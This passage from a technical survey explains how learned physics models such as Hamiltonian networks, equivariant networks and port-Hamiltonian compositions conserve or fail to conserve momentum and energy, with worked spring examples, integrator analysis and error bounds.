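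Both models end by computing an energy for each atom from the features that don't change when the system rotates, and summing them. The force on an atom is minus the gradient of the total energy with respect to that atom's position.

### From a symmetric energy to momentum

Gradient forces are derived from a learned potential energy Ê, with the force on atom i given by Fᵢ = −∂Ê/∂xᵢ. Direct forces are output by a network without being derived from an energy. If shifting every atom by the same small vector g leaves Ê unchanged, then g·Σᵢ ∂Ê/∂xᵢ = 0. This is true for every g, so the gradient forces add up to zero.

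A small rotation through an angle ε about an axis n moves atom i by ε n × xᵢ. If this leaves Ê unchanged too, then

0 = Σᵢ (n × xᵢ)·∂Ê/∂xᵢ = −n·Σᵢ xᵢ × Fᵢ

for every axis, so the total torque is also zero. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, give both results, the second for an isolated molecule.

The simulator moves the atoms according to Newton's law, mᵢv̇ᵢ = Fᵢ, using their known masses. The total momentum Σmᵢvᵢ therefore changes at the rate ΣFᵢ, and the total angular momentum Σmᵢxᵢ × vᵢ at the rate Σxᵢ × Fᵢ. Both rates are zero. This is an instance of Noether's theorem, with Ê as the energy function whose symmetry implies the conservation laws.

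Here the simulator conserves the true momentum, because the formula for momentum, unlike a Hamiltonian network's Ĥ, has no learned part. If the real molecule is also isolated and the simulation starts from the correct state, the simulated centre of mass moves as the real one does, apart from time-step and rounding errors. The conserved energy is partly learned, since it is the true kinetic energy plus Ê.

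The result depends on knowing the masses. Suppose a Hamiltonian network has an Ĥ that doesn't change under shifts, but has learned incorrect masses m̂ᵢ. The sum of its momentum variables pᵢ is constant, but its atoms move at velocities pᵢ/m̂ᵢ, so the true momentum Σmᵢvᵢ can vary.

Even with the correct masses, the individual forces can be wrong. If a force model makes the bond between two atoms twice as stiff as it should be, the atoms vibrate about 41% too fast while their total momentum stays exactly right.

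### Equivariant networks that conserve nothing

As Bigi and colleagues point out, direct forces lack these guarantees even if the network is equivariant. Two particles of mass one are enough to show why. Suppose an EGNN-style network gives them the accelerations

a₁ = w₁₂(x₁ − x₂),  a₂ = w₂₁(x₂ − x₁)

where the pair weights w₁₂ and w₂₁ take the place of φₓ and depend only on the distance and the particles' features. The accelerations rotate with the system, whatever the pair weights are. The total momentum changes at the rate

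a₁ + a₂ = (w₁₂ − w₂₁)(x₁ − x₂)

so it stays constant only if w₁₂ = w₂₁. The EGNN does not require this, because φₑ takes hᵢ and hⱼ in a particular order. If the particles have different features, swapping them can change the result.

Let w₁₂ = −1 and w₂₁ = 1, and start the particles at rest, one unit apart. Particle 1 accelerates towards particle 2, which accelerates away at the same rate. The gap stays constant, so the pair speeds up forever. After ten units of time, both particles have a speed of 10, and the system's momentum has risen from 0 to 20 and its kinetic energy from 0 to 100. Rotating the starting positions rotates the direction of motion by the same angle, as equivariance requires.

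Setting w₁₂ = w₂₁ conserves momentum. It also conserves angular momentum, because the forces point along the line between the particles. In the version of the EGNN that takes velocities, φᵥ must also equal one, or it will rescale the momentum that each particle already has.

Energy can still grow if the pair weights depend on velocity. Suppose both weights are −2 while the particles approach each other and −1 while they separate. Rotation doesn't affect whether two particles are approaching, so this rule is equivariant. The particles accelerate strongly towards each other, pass through and then slow down more gently, so each swing takes them √2 times as far apart as the one before. After ten swings, their greatest distance apart has grown 32-fold, but their total momentum is still zero.

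### Equal and opposite interactions

Some architectures build in Newton's third law, which makes the forces between two particles equal and opposite. *Learning to Simulate Unseen Physical Systems with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) defines the message from j to i as the negative of the message from i to j, which also halves the number of messages to compute. *NewtonNet* (2021) uses the third law to construct force-like vectors inside a force model.

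Antisymmetric messages guarantee momentum conservation only if their sums are used directly as the forces. If the sums at two particles are s and −s, and a learned function f converts them into forces, the total force is f(s) + f(−s), which need not be zero.

Prantl, Ummenhofer and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conservation of Momentum for Learning Particle-based Fluid Dynamics*, therefore put the constraint in the last layer of their fluid simulator and leave the earlier layers free. For particles of equal mass, the last layer corrects the position of particle i by

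Σⱼ (fᵢ + fⱼ) G(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where f stands for the features from the earlier layers and G is a learned function with G(−d) = −G(d). The program learns half of G's values and obtains the other half by reflecting them through the centre and changing their sign. Swapping i and j leaves fᵢ + fⱼ the same but reverses the sign of G, so the two contributions cancel. Gravity does change the fluid's momentum, so fixed code applies it before the network acts. In one comparison, adding this layer reduced the momentum error from 0.095 to zero.

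Prantl and colleagues also trained a network on columns of liquid resting on a solid floor and tested it on liquid in free fall. Without the antisymmetry constraint, a network can fit the resting columns by learning a constant upward push that cancels gravity. In free fall, the unconstrained version had an error of 46.4, compared with 19.7 for a conventional fluid solver. The antisymmetric version cannot push an isolated body of liquid in any direction, and its error was 3.3 times smaller than the solver's. This test is unusually favorable to the constraint because the training data allowed the mistake that the constraint prevents.

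This network conserves linear momentum even though it has no built-in rotational symmetry, but it is not guaranteed to conserve angular momentum. For example, an upward force on a particle at (1, 0) and an equal downward force on one at (−1, 0) cancel, but they start the pair spinning.

One remedy is to push only along gradients of quantities that stay the same when the whole object shifts or rotates. *Momentum-Conserving Graph Neural Networks for Deformable Objects* (Wang, Numerow and colleagues, 2026) uses the lengths of a mesh's edges. For cloth it adds the angles between neighbouring triangles, because forces along the edges of a flat sheet cannot bend it. The network, MomentumGNN, outputs a multiplier for each gradient. The argument above for Ê applies to each length and angle separately, so the combined push changes neither momentum nor angular momentum, whatever the multipliers are.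 Energy can still change, because the pushes need not come from any single energy function.

In one test, a deformed model of an armadillo started at rest with no outside forces. An ordinary mesh network soon made it rotate out of the scene, while MomentumGNN kept its linear and angular momentum close to zero. Correcting the ordinary network's velocities to restore the correct momentum kept the armadillo in view, but its body still moved incorrectly.

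Sharma and Fink (2026), in *Learning coarse-step dynamics and internal mechanical response with graph networks*, point out that forces along the line between two particles are too restrictive for long time steps, over which bending and twisting can add up to a sideways push. In their earlier design, Dynami-CAL GraphNet, each edge also transfers angular momentum in equal and opposite amounts, and each particle has a spin that can absorb it. If the data contain no spins, the network infers them, so the conserved total includes a learned quantity, much as it does in a Hamiltonian network. Their newer model solves for each particle's motion separately to save computation, and they do not assume that it conserves either kind of momentum exactly after a time step.

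These constraints can make training harder. *A Pioneering Neural Network Method for Efficient and Robust Fluid Simulation* (2024) reports that antisymmetry limits what a fluid network can learn and combines antisymmetric layers with unconstrained ones. If an unconstrained layer contributes directly to the output, the total force may no longer be zero.

For direct forces, Bigi and colleagues use a simpler correction that subtracts the net force and torque from every prediction. This restores conservation of linear and angular momentum, but not of energy. If the program shares the correction among all the atoms, an error in the forces predicted for one molecule also adds a small force to every other molecule, however far away.

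### Reflections, gravity and walls

The EGNN proof uses only QᵀQ = I, which is true of reflections as well as rotations. E(n) is the group of all shifts, rotations and reflections in n dimensions, and SE(n) is the same group without reflections.

Whether a network respects reflections as well as rotations affects which forces it can predict. Suppose three atoms of different elements are at rest in a plane. Reflection in that plane leaves the atoms where they are, so a network that respects reflections must predict forces that are also unchanged. These forces cannot point out of the plane. A network that respects only rotations could predict an out-of-plane force, for example along the cross product of two displacements between atoms. For molecules the stricter requirement is correct, because electromagnetic interactions are symmetric under reflection.

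NequIP applies the stricter requirement by giving each feature a parity, which is +1 if the feature keeps its sign when all positions change sign and −1 if it changes sign too. Displacements and forces have parity −1. The cross product of two displacements has parity (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the network never adds it to a force.

The EGNN's features have no parity labels and are the same for a molecule and its mirror image. This is correct for energy, which mirror-image molecules share, but would be wrong for the direction in which a sugar solution rotates polarised light, which is opposite for the two.

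The assumption of full symmetry is false if the surroundings favour a direction or a place. For example, a fully equivariant network that receives only a ball's position and velocity can never predict that a ball at rest in mid-air will fall, however much data it trains on. Every rotation about the ball leaves this input unchanged, so it must also leave the predicted acceleration unchanged, and only zero acceleration is unchanged by every rotation.

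*Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2022) requires equivariance only for the rotations and reflections that leave the direction of gravity unchanged. Alternatively, a network can take gravity as an input vector that rotates with everything else. More generally, *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rotation-invariant network can represent a quantity that depends on orientation only if the orientation is one of its inputs.

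A magnetic field has parity +1, so treating it as an ordinary vector input would give the wrong behaviour under reflection.

Walls break the symmetry under shifts, as the wall did for the block on its spring. If a fluid simulator includes the wall as a set of particles, shifting the wall and the liquid together is a symmetry again, but the liquid alone can still lose momentum to the wall. Chemists often use a periodic box, in which an atom that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. Shifting all the atoms in the box changes nothing, but rotating them relative to the box does, so gradient forces conserve momentum but not angular momentum.

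Some outside influences require more information as well as a different symmetry. In their review *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics*, Wu, Wan and colleagues (2026) note that a force model for materials in an external field may need extra state variables. At an electrified surface, for example, the forces depend on the voltage as well as the atoms' positions.

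## From a guarantee about the model to the computed trajectory and the true energy

The guarantee that Ĥ stays constant does not rule out two errors. The integrator, the numerical method that computes the rollout one step at a time, may cause Ĥ to drift, and even a constant Ĥ may differ from the true energy H. Both errors have bounds, and the spring is simple enough that we can work out the bounds by hand.

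### Two ways to take a step

Suppose a network has learned the spring's energy perfectly, so q changes at the rate p and p at the rate −q. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, treats both rates as fixed for a time h:

q′ = q + hp,  p′ = p − hq

Squaring and adding these gives q′² + p′² = (1 + h²)(q² + p²), so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the energy grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps, or roughly 16 cycles. With h = 0.01, covering the same time takes 10,000 steps, and the energy still grows by a factor of 2.7. All of this growth comes from the integrator, since the network has made no error.

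Symplectic Euler updates the momentum first and then uses the new momentum to update the position:

p′ = p − hq,  q′ = q + hp′

Each update is a shear, like a layer of a SympNet, so the step preserves area. It also conserves p² + q² − hpq exactly. To check this, substitute for q′ and then for p′:

p′² + q′² − hp′q′ = p′² + q² + hp′q = p² + q² − hpq

The computed points therefore stay on one ellipse. With h = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the energy stays within about 5% of its initial value however long the rollout runs. The points stay on an ellipse only if h < 2. For larger steps, the curves of constant p² + q² − hpq are no longer closed, and the state can grow without bound along one of them.

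### Shadow Hamiltonians

The function (p² + q² − hpq)/2 is the energy of a slightly different system. If we multiply it by a constant that corrects the speed (1.0017 for h = 0.1), the system's exact motion passes through every point that symplectic Euler computes. Such a function is called a shadow Hamiltonian or modified Hamiltonian. Backward error analysis studies integrators through the nearby equations that they solve exactly or almost exactly.

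The spring is unusual in having an exact shadow Hamiltonian. Hu, Martín de Diego and colleagues (2026) summarise the general theory in *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods*. A symplectic integrator of order r with step size h has a shadow Hamiltonian that differs from H by an amount proportional to hʳ, provided H is analytic, meaning that a Taylor series represents it near every point. The series for the shadow Hamiltonian usually diverges, so mathematicians cut it off where the error is smallest, which leaves an exponentially small mismatch with the integrator at each step. While the rollout stays in a bounded region, its energy error remains of order hʳ for a time that grows exponentially as h shrinks. With a non-symplectic integrator, the energy error typically grows in proportion to time, so even a more accurate non-symplectic integrator eventually does worse.

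When the integrator runs a Hamiltonian network, the shadow is close to the learned energy Ĥ, and the theory doesn't cover the true energy H. In *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, Hairer also limits this theory, backward error analysis, to cases where the step size times the system's highest frequency is small. A learned energy can have higher frequencies than the true one, so it may need shorter steps. For example, suppose a network learns the spring's energy plus the small ripple from Li and colleagues' chain of masses, with k = 100. The ripple can raise the stiffness from 1 to 51 and the frequency from 1 to about 7. The largest stable step for symplectic Euler then falls from 2 to about 0.28.

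### How much Verlet integration can drift

Simulations of molecules at constant energy mostly use the Verlet method. For particles of mass one and potential energy V, a step consists of half a momentum update, a full position update and another half momentum update:

p* = p − (h/2)∇V(q),  q′ = q + hp*,  p′ = p* − (h/2)∇V(q′)

For the spring, this method conserves p² + (1 − h²/4)q², so the energy varies by 0.25% when h = 0.1 and the initial state is the same.

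For other systems, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, apply a theorem from *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer/Verlet method*, by Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, to force models. After a time T, the energy error is at most

Ch² + C_N hᴺT,  for T up to h⁻ᴺ

The first term covers an oscillation that doesn't grow, and the second allows a slow drift. N is a whole number that can be larger for smoother energy functions. If h = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the factor hᴺT is 1 for N = 2 and 0.0001 for N = 4.

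A large constant C_N can cancel this advantage. C_N depends on the size of the energy's derivatives up to order N + 1 in the region the rollout visits, and each further derivative of the ripple above is 100 times larger. Fu and colleagues therefore use the largest step at which a force model still conserves energy as an indirect measure of how well-behaved its derivatives are.

If the learned energy has a kink or a jump, the required derivatives don't exist there, so the theorem does not apply. An activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero can create kinks, and limiting each atom's interactions to a fixed number of nearest neighbours can create jumps, because the list of neighbours can change suddenly. Such flaws cause drift in practice. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Evaluation to Design* that the smoothness of a force model's energy along stretched bonds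 correlates strongly with the stability of its simulations.

The Verlet method also needs an energy of the form T(p) + V(q), with no terms that mix position and momentum. Force models with gradient forces meet this condition, but a general Hamiltonian network may not. In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) ran a Hamiltonian network for a pendulum with a Verlet-style method. The largest error in the true energy rose from 0.00028 after 20 units of time to 0.00077 after 100. When they ran the same network with RK4, a standard fourth-order integrator that isn't symplectic, the error after 100 units was 0.00029.

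They suggest either learning T and V separately or using the implicit midpoint rule, which is symplectic for any Hamiltonian. Each step of the midpoint rule requires solving z′ = z + hJ∇Ĥ((z + z′)/2) for the next state z′.

### Why a symplectic method rarely conserves energy exactly

Zhong Ge and Jerrold Marsden, in *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988), considered systems with no conserved quantities other than functions of the energy. They showed that if a fixed-step integrator for such a system is symplectic and conserves the energy exactly, it must follow the exact trajectories, though possibly at the wrong speed. For most systems nobody can compute those trajectories exactly, so a practical method has to give up either symplecticity or exact energy conservation.

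*Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) outlines the reason. For small steps, a symplectic method produces motion under some shadow Hamiltonian. If that motion keeps H constant, motion under H also keeps the shadow Hamiltonian constant. Since motion under H conserves no quantity independent of H, the shadow Hamiltonian must be a function of H, so both motions follow the same trajectories.

On the spring, the implicit midpoint rule preserves both energy and area because each step rotates the state around the origin, through an angle of 2 arctan(h/2). With h = 0.1, this angle is slightly less than the exact 0.1, and after 1,000 steps the block is 0.083 radians behind. The computed trajectory follows the exact path at the wrong speed, as the theorem requires. *On the Existence of Energy-Preserving Symplectic Integrators Based upon Gauss Collocation Formulae* (2010) explains that symplectic methods of this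 family conserve every quadratic energy function, which covers the spring but not the pendulum.

*Adaptive Hamiltonian Variational Integrators and Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (2017) describes methods that conserve energy exactly by adjusting the size of each step. These methods are symplectic only in an enlarged phase space that includes time and energy as variables. Shibberu argues in *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?* that the theorem still applies to them, because they are ordinary fixed-step methods in the enlarged space.

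### Rounding error

Computers also round every result. Single precision, which many networks use, has a relative rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If each step adds one such error to the energy, the total error after a million steps is typically about 0.006% of the energy when the errors are random and independent, but 6% when they all have the same sign. In double precision, the corresponding fractions are about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁰.

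Kemunto and colleagues also applied RK4 to the pendulum's true equations in double precision. After 10,000 steps of 0.01, the energy was wrong by 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which they attribute to rounding. The integrator is a likelier cause. On the spring, RK4 loses a fraction h⁶/72 of the energy at each step, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ over the whole run, which is similar in size to the pendulum's error. The pendulum's error was about four million times smaller than that of their trained Hamiltonian networks, so with steps this short, nearly all of the networks' true-energy error came from the difference between Ĥ and H.

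### A bound on the true energy for any model

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, derive a bound that applies whether or not a model has Hamiltonian structure. Write the learned rate of change as F̂(z) = J∇H(z) + e(z), where e is the error, and suppose that |e(z)| ≤ δ everywhere in a stated region. This δ is the vector-field error. Along the model's own rollout, the true energy changes at the rate

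dH/dt = ∇HᵀF̂ = ∇HᵀJ∇H + ∇Hᵀe = ∇Hᵀe

because J is antisymmetric. This rate is never larger than δ|∇H|, so after a time T

|H(T) − H(0)| ≤ T·δ·sup|∇H|

where sup|∇H| is the steepest slope of H in the region. The bound grows in proportion to time, and it requires the rollout to stay in the region throughout.

An unconstrained network can come close to this bound. Suppose its only error on the spring is an outward push of constant size δ = 0.01. The radius then grows by 0.01 per unit of time, so a rollout that starts at radius 1 reaches 1.1 after ten units. The energy rises from 0.5 to 0.605, a change of 0.105. The slope of H equals the radius, so the bound is then 10 × 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.11.

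### A better bound for Hamiltonian networks

For a Hamiltonian network, e = J∇E, where E = Ĥ − H. Because Ĥ is constant along the rollout, any change in H must equal the opposite change in E:

H(T) − H(0) = −[E(T) − E(0)]

If E varied only slightly across the region, the true energy would stay nearly constant forever. Gruver and colleagues accept this step but say that a small δ doesn't imply a small variation in E, because small differences in gradient can add up to a large difference in value.

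That is correct for an unbounded region. But their own bound for general models assumes a bounded region, and if that region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the same assumption limits E as well. J only rotates vectors, so |∇E| = |e| ≤ δ. Along the straight line from the starting state to the current one, E can change by at most δ times the length of the line. If D is the diameter of the region, the greatest distance between any two of its points, then

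|H(T) − H(0)| ≤ δ·D

and time has dropped out. The rollout may travel a very long way, but E depends only on where it is, so the length of its path doesn't matter.

In the spring example, suppose that δ = 0.01 throughout a disc of radius 1.1 and that the rollout starts at radius 1. D is 2.2, so the energy can differ from its initial value of 0.5 by at most 0.022, which keeps the radius between 0.978 and 1.022. To leave the disc, the state would first have to pass through radii between 1.022 and 1.1, but the bound still applies there and rules those radii out. The rollout therefore stays in the disc, and the bound holds at all times. The same argument works for any δ below about 0.048.

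| Spring, δ = 0.01, disc of radius 1.1 | Any model | Hamiltonian network |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-error bound at T = 1 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Energy-error bound at T = 5 | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| Energy-error bound at T = 1,000 | None, since the rollout may have left | 0.022 |
| Time for which the bound keeps the rollout inside | About 9.5 | Unlimited |

The Hamiltonian bound is also close to the worst case. If Ĥ = H + 0.01q, the vector-field error is exactly 0.01 everywhere. From (1, 0), the learned motion is a circle around (−0.01, 0), which reaches (−1.02, 0) half a cycle later. The true energy has then risen from 0.5 to 0.5202, an error of 0.0202, and it returns to 0.5 by the end of the cycle.

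Hu and colleagues give a related bound of twice the largest value of |H − Ĥ − c| on the contour of Ĥ that the rollout follows, for any constant c. Their bound doesn't need a convex region, but it needs a bound on the energy error itself.

The results from Kemunto and colleagues are consistent with this. The average true-energy error of their ordinary networks grew from 0.0003 after 2 units of time to 0.009 after 100. For their Hamiltonian networks, it levelled off at about 0.0002 within the first 10 units. On the square where q and p lie between −1 and 1, Ĥ differed from H by at most 0.0002 after they removed the constant offset, so the bound from Hu and colleagues would be 0.0004. This isn't a strict check, because the most energetic test orbits leave the square. Gruver and colleagues saw the energy error of Hamiltonian networks grow during their rollouts, but an error can grow for some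 time before it reaches a fixed limit.

### When the bound fails

The bound needs δ to hold at every state in the region. A training or test loss is an average over sampled states, so large errors in a small part of the region may hardly affect it.

The rollout also has to stay in the region. For the spring, the bound ensures this because the contours of H are closed and the start is far enough from the edge. But if a pendulum starts with slightly too little energy to go over the top, a small energy error can carry it over, and its angle may then keep increasing until it leaves any bounded region.

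Convexity fails for many molecular systems. If two atoms in a liquid swap places, the straight line between the two arrangements moves them through each other, and a force model is unlikely to be accurate where atoms overlap. A longer path that avoids the overlap also gives a bound, with its length in place of D, provided the forces are accurate all along it. If the accurate region consists of two separate pieces, δ does not bound the difference in E between them.

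Even where the bound holds, it can be too loose to be useful. Since a force model's kinetic energy is exact, the bound depends only on distances between atomic positions. In a periodic box 10 ångströms wide, an atom can end up 8.7 ångströms from where it started. If the force on each atom is wrong by at most 0.01 electronvolts per ångström, the bound allows an energy error of 0.087 electronvolts per atom, even ignoring overlaps, which is more than three times the typical thermal energy at room temperature (about 0.026 electronvolts).

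For a computed rollout z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, the integrator's error has to be added:

|H(zₙ) − H(z₀)| ≤ |Ĥ(zₙ) − Ĥ(z₀)| + δD

The program can calculate the first term on the right as it runs because it has Ĥ. Only the second term depends on how well the network has learned the true system.

### Training through an integrator

Training can also make Ĥ differ from H if it fits integrator steps to recorded states, as in the method Lutter and Peters describe. Hu and colleagues show that, for the two symplectic integrators they study, a perfect fit gives a function other than H, which they call an inverse modified Hamiltonian. It differs from H by an amount proportional to h for symplectic Euler and to h² for the implicit midpoint rule, and more data can't remove the difference.

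For the spring and symplectic Euler, the perfect fit is approximately (p² + q² + hpq)/2. Its extra term has the opposite sign to the one in the shadow Hamiltonian, so the two errors cancel, and running the network with the same integrator and step size reproduces the true motion exactly. Switching to a much more accurate integrator makes the predictions worse, because the rollout then follows the contours of the wrong energy function. With h = 0.1, the true energy would rise and fall by about 5%.

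Hu and colleagues reduce this error by fitting the same trajectories at several step sizes and combining the results so that the leading errors cancel. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) uses the formula for the modified Hamiltonian to correct the error after training, without further simulation.

### Long-time error theorems

A bound on energy doesn't say where the system will be. For one class of systems, Chen and Tao (2021), in *Data-driven Prediction of General Hamiltonian Dynamics via Learning Exactly-Symplectic Maps*, prove a bound on the whole state. Their network learns a function Ŝ of the old position and the new momentum, and the next state comes from solving

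p = p′ + h∂Ŝ/∂q,  q′ = q + h∂Ŝ/∂p′

This is symplectic Euler with Ŝ in place of H, and the step is exactly symplectic for any weights. If the derivatives of Ŝ are accurate to within a multiple of ε, the errors in position and momentum after a time T are at most CεT, for T up to 1/ε and some constant C.

The theorem covers integrable systems, which have as many independent, compatible conserved quantities as position coordinates. Their bounded motion consists of steady rotations in a suitable set of angles. A pendulum shows why the error grows only linearly. Its frequency depends on its energy, so a bounded energy error keeps the frequency error bounded, and the timing error grows in proportion to T. If the energy drifted steadily, the frequency error would also grow, and the timing error would grow as T².

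Chen and Tao contrast their result with a bound for explicit Euler rollouts of a general learned vector field, (e^(LT) − 1)(δ + Lh/2)/L, where L limits how quickly the true vector field varies from place to place. For L = 1, δ = 0.01, T = 10 and very small steps, the bound allows an error of 220. This comparison makes the advantage look larger than it usually is. Their example that reaches the exponential bound is a system whose state grows exponentially, while the error of a non-symplectic model of an integrable system would more often grow as T².

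The theorem also has demanding conditions. It excludes starting states whose frequencies are too close to simple whole-number ratios, although these become rarer as ε shrinks. Ŝ must be analytic, and its derivatives must be accurate even for complex values of its inputs, which no test on recorded data can check. Without a value for C, the theorem gives the rate of growth but no numerical limit. It does not cover chaotic systems, where a single tiny error can grow exponentially. Chen and Tao still saw linear growth from a non-chaotic start in an experiment outside the theorem's scope, on the Hénon–Heiles model of stars orbiting a galactic centre.

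Chen, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2021), in *KAM Theory Meets Statistical Learning Theory*, study Hamiltonian networks trained on integrable systems. By the Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser (KAM) theorem, most of the regular motions of such a system survive a small enough change to its energy function. Chen, Matsubara and Yaguchi treat Ĥ − H as the change and use statistical learning theory to bound its size, with high probability, from the training error. Their version of the theorem requires the frequencies to vary with the conserved quantities, which excludes systems of ideal springs. It also takes the change to be a fixed function multiplied by a shrinking number, so all the derivatives of the change shrink too. A bound on the size of Ĥ − H alone doesn't ensure this, as the ripple shows, so the argument seems to need a bound on the derivatives too.

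Other theorems rely on assumptions about the trained map. *Symplectic Neural Flows for Modeling and Discovery* (2024) builds its network, SympFlow, from exact Hamiltonian motions, so the whole rollout follows a known energy function that varies with time. The paper's error estimate applies after training and assumes that the rollout stays almost entirely within the region where the network has learned accurately. The experiments support this assumption, but it is unproven. The argument showing that the spring stays in its disc does not apply here, because a time-varying energy function need not stay constant along the motion.

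*Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps from Numerical-Scheme Residuals for Long-Time Multiscale Simulation* (2025) proves linear error growth for a class of systems with very fast vibrations, but only while the slower motion doesn't amplify errors too much. *Symplectic Neural Operators for Learning Infinite Dimensional Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) treats systems such as waves, whose state is a whole function. Its network can take much longer steps than an integrator, and it provably nearly conserves a modified Hamiltonian if a small extra Hamiltonian can represent the network's error. Short integrator steps have an approximate modified Hamiltonian because they barely change the state, but a long learned step may have none, even if it is exactly symplectic.

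## Which guarantees survive when components are combined or random

A world model usually has several parts. One network might estimate where objects are, another predict how they move, and a third predict how a robot's hand pushes them. Some parts may be random, such as the diffusion model that Bukowski and colleagues trained. Even if every part has some property, the whole may not. If every part is equivariant, the whole is too, as long as the parts use the same rule for transforming the data they exchange. Energy conservation also depends on how the parts are connected.

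### Chaining equivariant parts

Suppose one part computes y = f(x) and the next computes m(y). Write ρ_X(g), ρ_Y(g) and ρ_Z(g) for the effect of a transformation g on the input, the intermediate data and the final output. If both parts are equivariant,

m(f(ρ_X(g)x)) = m(ρ_Y(g)f(x)) = ρ_Z(g)m(f(x))

so the chain is equivariant too, whatever the weights are.

Both steps must use the same ρ_Y. Suppose f outputs the direction of the nearest object, (d₁, d₂), which rotates with the scene. The next step, m, takes these as two numbers that rotation doesn't affect, like a charge and a temperature, and returns d₁ as an energy. On its own, m is trivially invariant, because its input is assumed not to change. But a quarter turn of the scene changes the direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the energy from 1 to 0.

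Testing the chain with rotations alone can miss a parity mismatch. Suppose f outputs the cross product of two displacements, which has parity +1, and m rescales it and outputs it as a force, which should have parity −1. The chain then respects rotations but not reflections.

### Joining parts that conserve energy

Take two blocks, each on its own spring and each conserving its own energy, (q² + p²)/2. Now join them by adding a force on each block that depends on the other's position:

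ṗ₁ = −q₁ + cq₂,  ṗ₂ = −q₂ − cq₁

The sum of their energies changes at the rate c(q₂p₁ − q₁p₂). For c = 0.1, the blocks can swing about a quarter of a cycle apart while their total energy grows more than 500-fold in ten cycles. All the extra energy comes from the connection, so neither block's model is wrong.

Port-Hamiltonian modelling prevents this by keeping track of power. Each part has ports through which it exchanges energy, and each port has a flow f, such as a velocity or a current, and an effort e, such as a force or a voltage. Their product is the power leaving the part. Li, Khosrovian and colleagues (2026), in *Dirac-Interconnected Neural Elements*, join parts A and B by requiring

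f_A + f_B = 0,  e_A = e_B

The total power leaving the two parts is then e_A(f_A + f_B) = 0, so whatever leaves one enters the other.

Two masses joined by a spring show how this works. Let the masses have energies T₁(p₁) and T₂(p₂), and let the spring have energy V(s) when stretched by s. The velocities are v₁ = dT₁/dp₁ and v₂ = dT₂/dp₂, and the tension is F = dV/ds. The tension pulls the masses towards each other, so

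ṗ₁ = F,  ṡ = v₂ − v₁,  ṗ₂ = −F

and the total energy changes at the rate

v₁F + F(v₂ − v₁) − v₂F = 0

This holds for any three differentiable functions, so three separate networks can supply them. The sum of the learned energies stays constant even if all three networks are wrong, and so does p₁ + p₂.

For larger systems, engineers describe the connection by a Dirac structure, the set of all flows and efforts that the connection permits. Every permitted combination must have zero total power, and the number of independent constraints must equal the number of ports. *Port-Hamiltonian systems on graphs* (2011) points out that joining two Dirac structures gives another Dirac structure, which is not generally true of symplectic structures. *Port-Hamiltonian nonlinear systems* (2024) explains that port-Hamiltonian systems joined in this way therefore form a larger port-Hamiltonian system, whose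 energy is the sum of their energies.

There is an exception when the constraints vary with the state. *Interconnection of port-Hamiltonian systems is not dynamical* (Kirchhoff, 2026) gives an example in which eliminating the shared ports adds trajectories that the original connected parts don't have. This can't happen if the Dirac structures are constant, as they are for the two masses.

### Combining separately trained networks

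Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a separate network on each of two simulated masses with a spring and a damper, using 100 trajectories for each. They joined the networks through an antisymmetric matrix, which balances power for the same reason J conserves Ĥ. The combined model accurately predicted the joined system without any data from it. When they treated the connection as unknown, they could fit it from four single-step observations. They also built a chain of ten masses from the same networks without retraining.

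They bound the combined model's error in terms of the errors of its parts. Suppose that part i has an error of at most εᵢ in its predicted rate of change and ηᵢ in the gradient of its energy. If the connection is known and has strength σ, the combined rate of change is wrong by at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + σ(η₁ + η₂)

For two parts, the last term of the theorem's bound is 2ση₂. I think this is a mistake, because the first part's gradient error also affects the second part, and the printed bound can be too small when η₁ is larger than η₂.

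The time-independent energy bound for Hamiltonian networks extends to systems made of several parts. If there is no friction or outside force and the connection between the parts is known, the true total energy can change by at most η₁D₁ + η₂D₂ + …, where Dᵢ is the diameter of the convex region in which part i is accurate.

However, each part must stay in its region, and joining the parts can drive them out. If ten equal springs pass all their energy to one of them, that spring swings √10 (about 3.2) times as far as it did alone. *BRICKS-WM* (2026) similarly requires the signals between a reused background model and a new agent to follow the same distribution as in training.

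Li, Khosrovian and colleagues learn the connection along with the parts, using a matrix construction that balances power whatever the weights are. They tested it on two systems by joining subsystems that had been trained separately. Compared with ordinary networks joined the same way, the mean squared error was 157 times smaller for two rigidly coupled masses and 69 times smaller for a hydraulic system driving a mechanical one. In two other tests, when they replaced the construction with a penalty, the equation solver failed in most runs. All the data came from simulations, and the method does not cover connections that vary with the state, which many robots have.

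A balanced connection doesn't stop a component from creating energy internally. Li, Khosrovian and colleagues don't constrain the sign of their learned friction, so a learned damper could add energy instead of removing it. Something similar happened in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026), where a friction term that could take either sign learned a slightly negative rate for a system that conserves energy. Restricting the sign of the friction term prevents this. *Port-metriplectic neural networks* (2022) also accounts for heat, using ports that exchange both energy and entropy.

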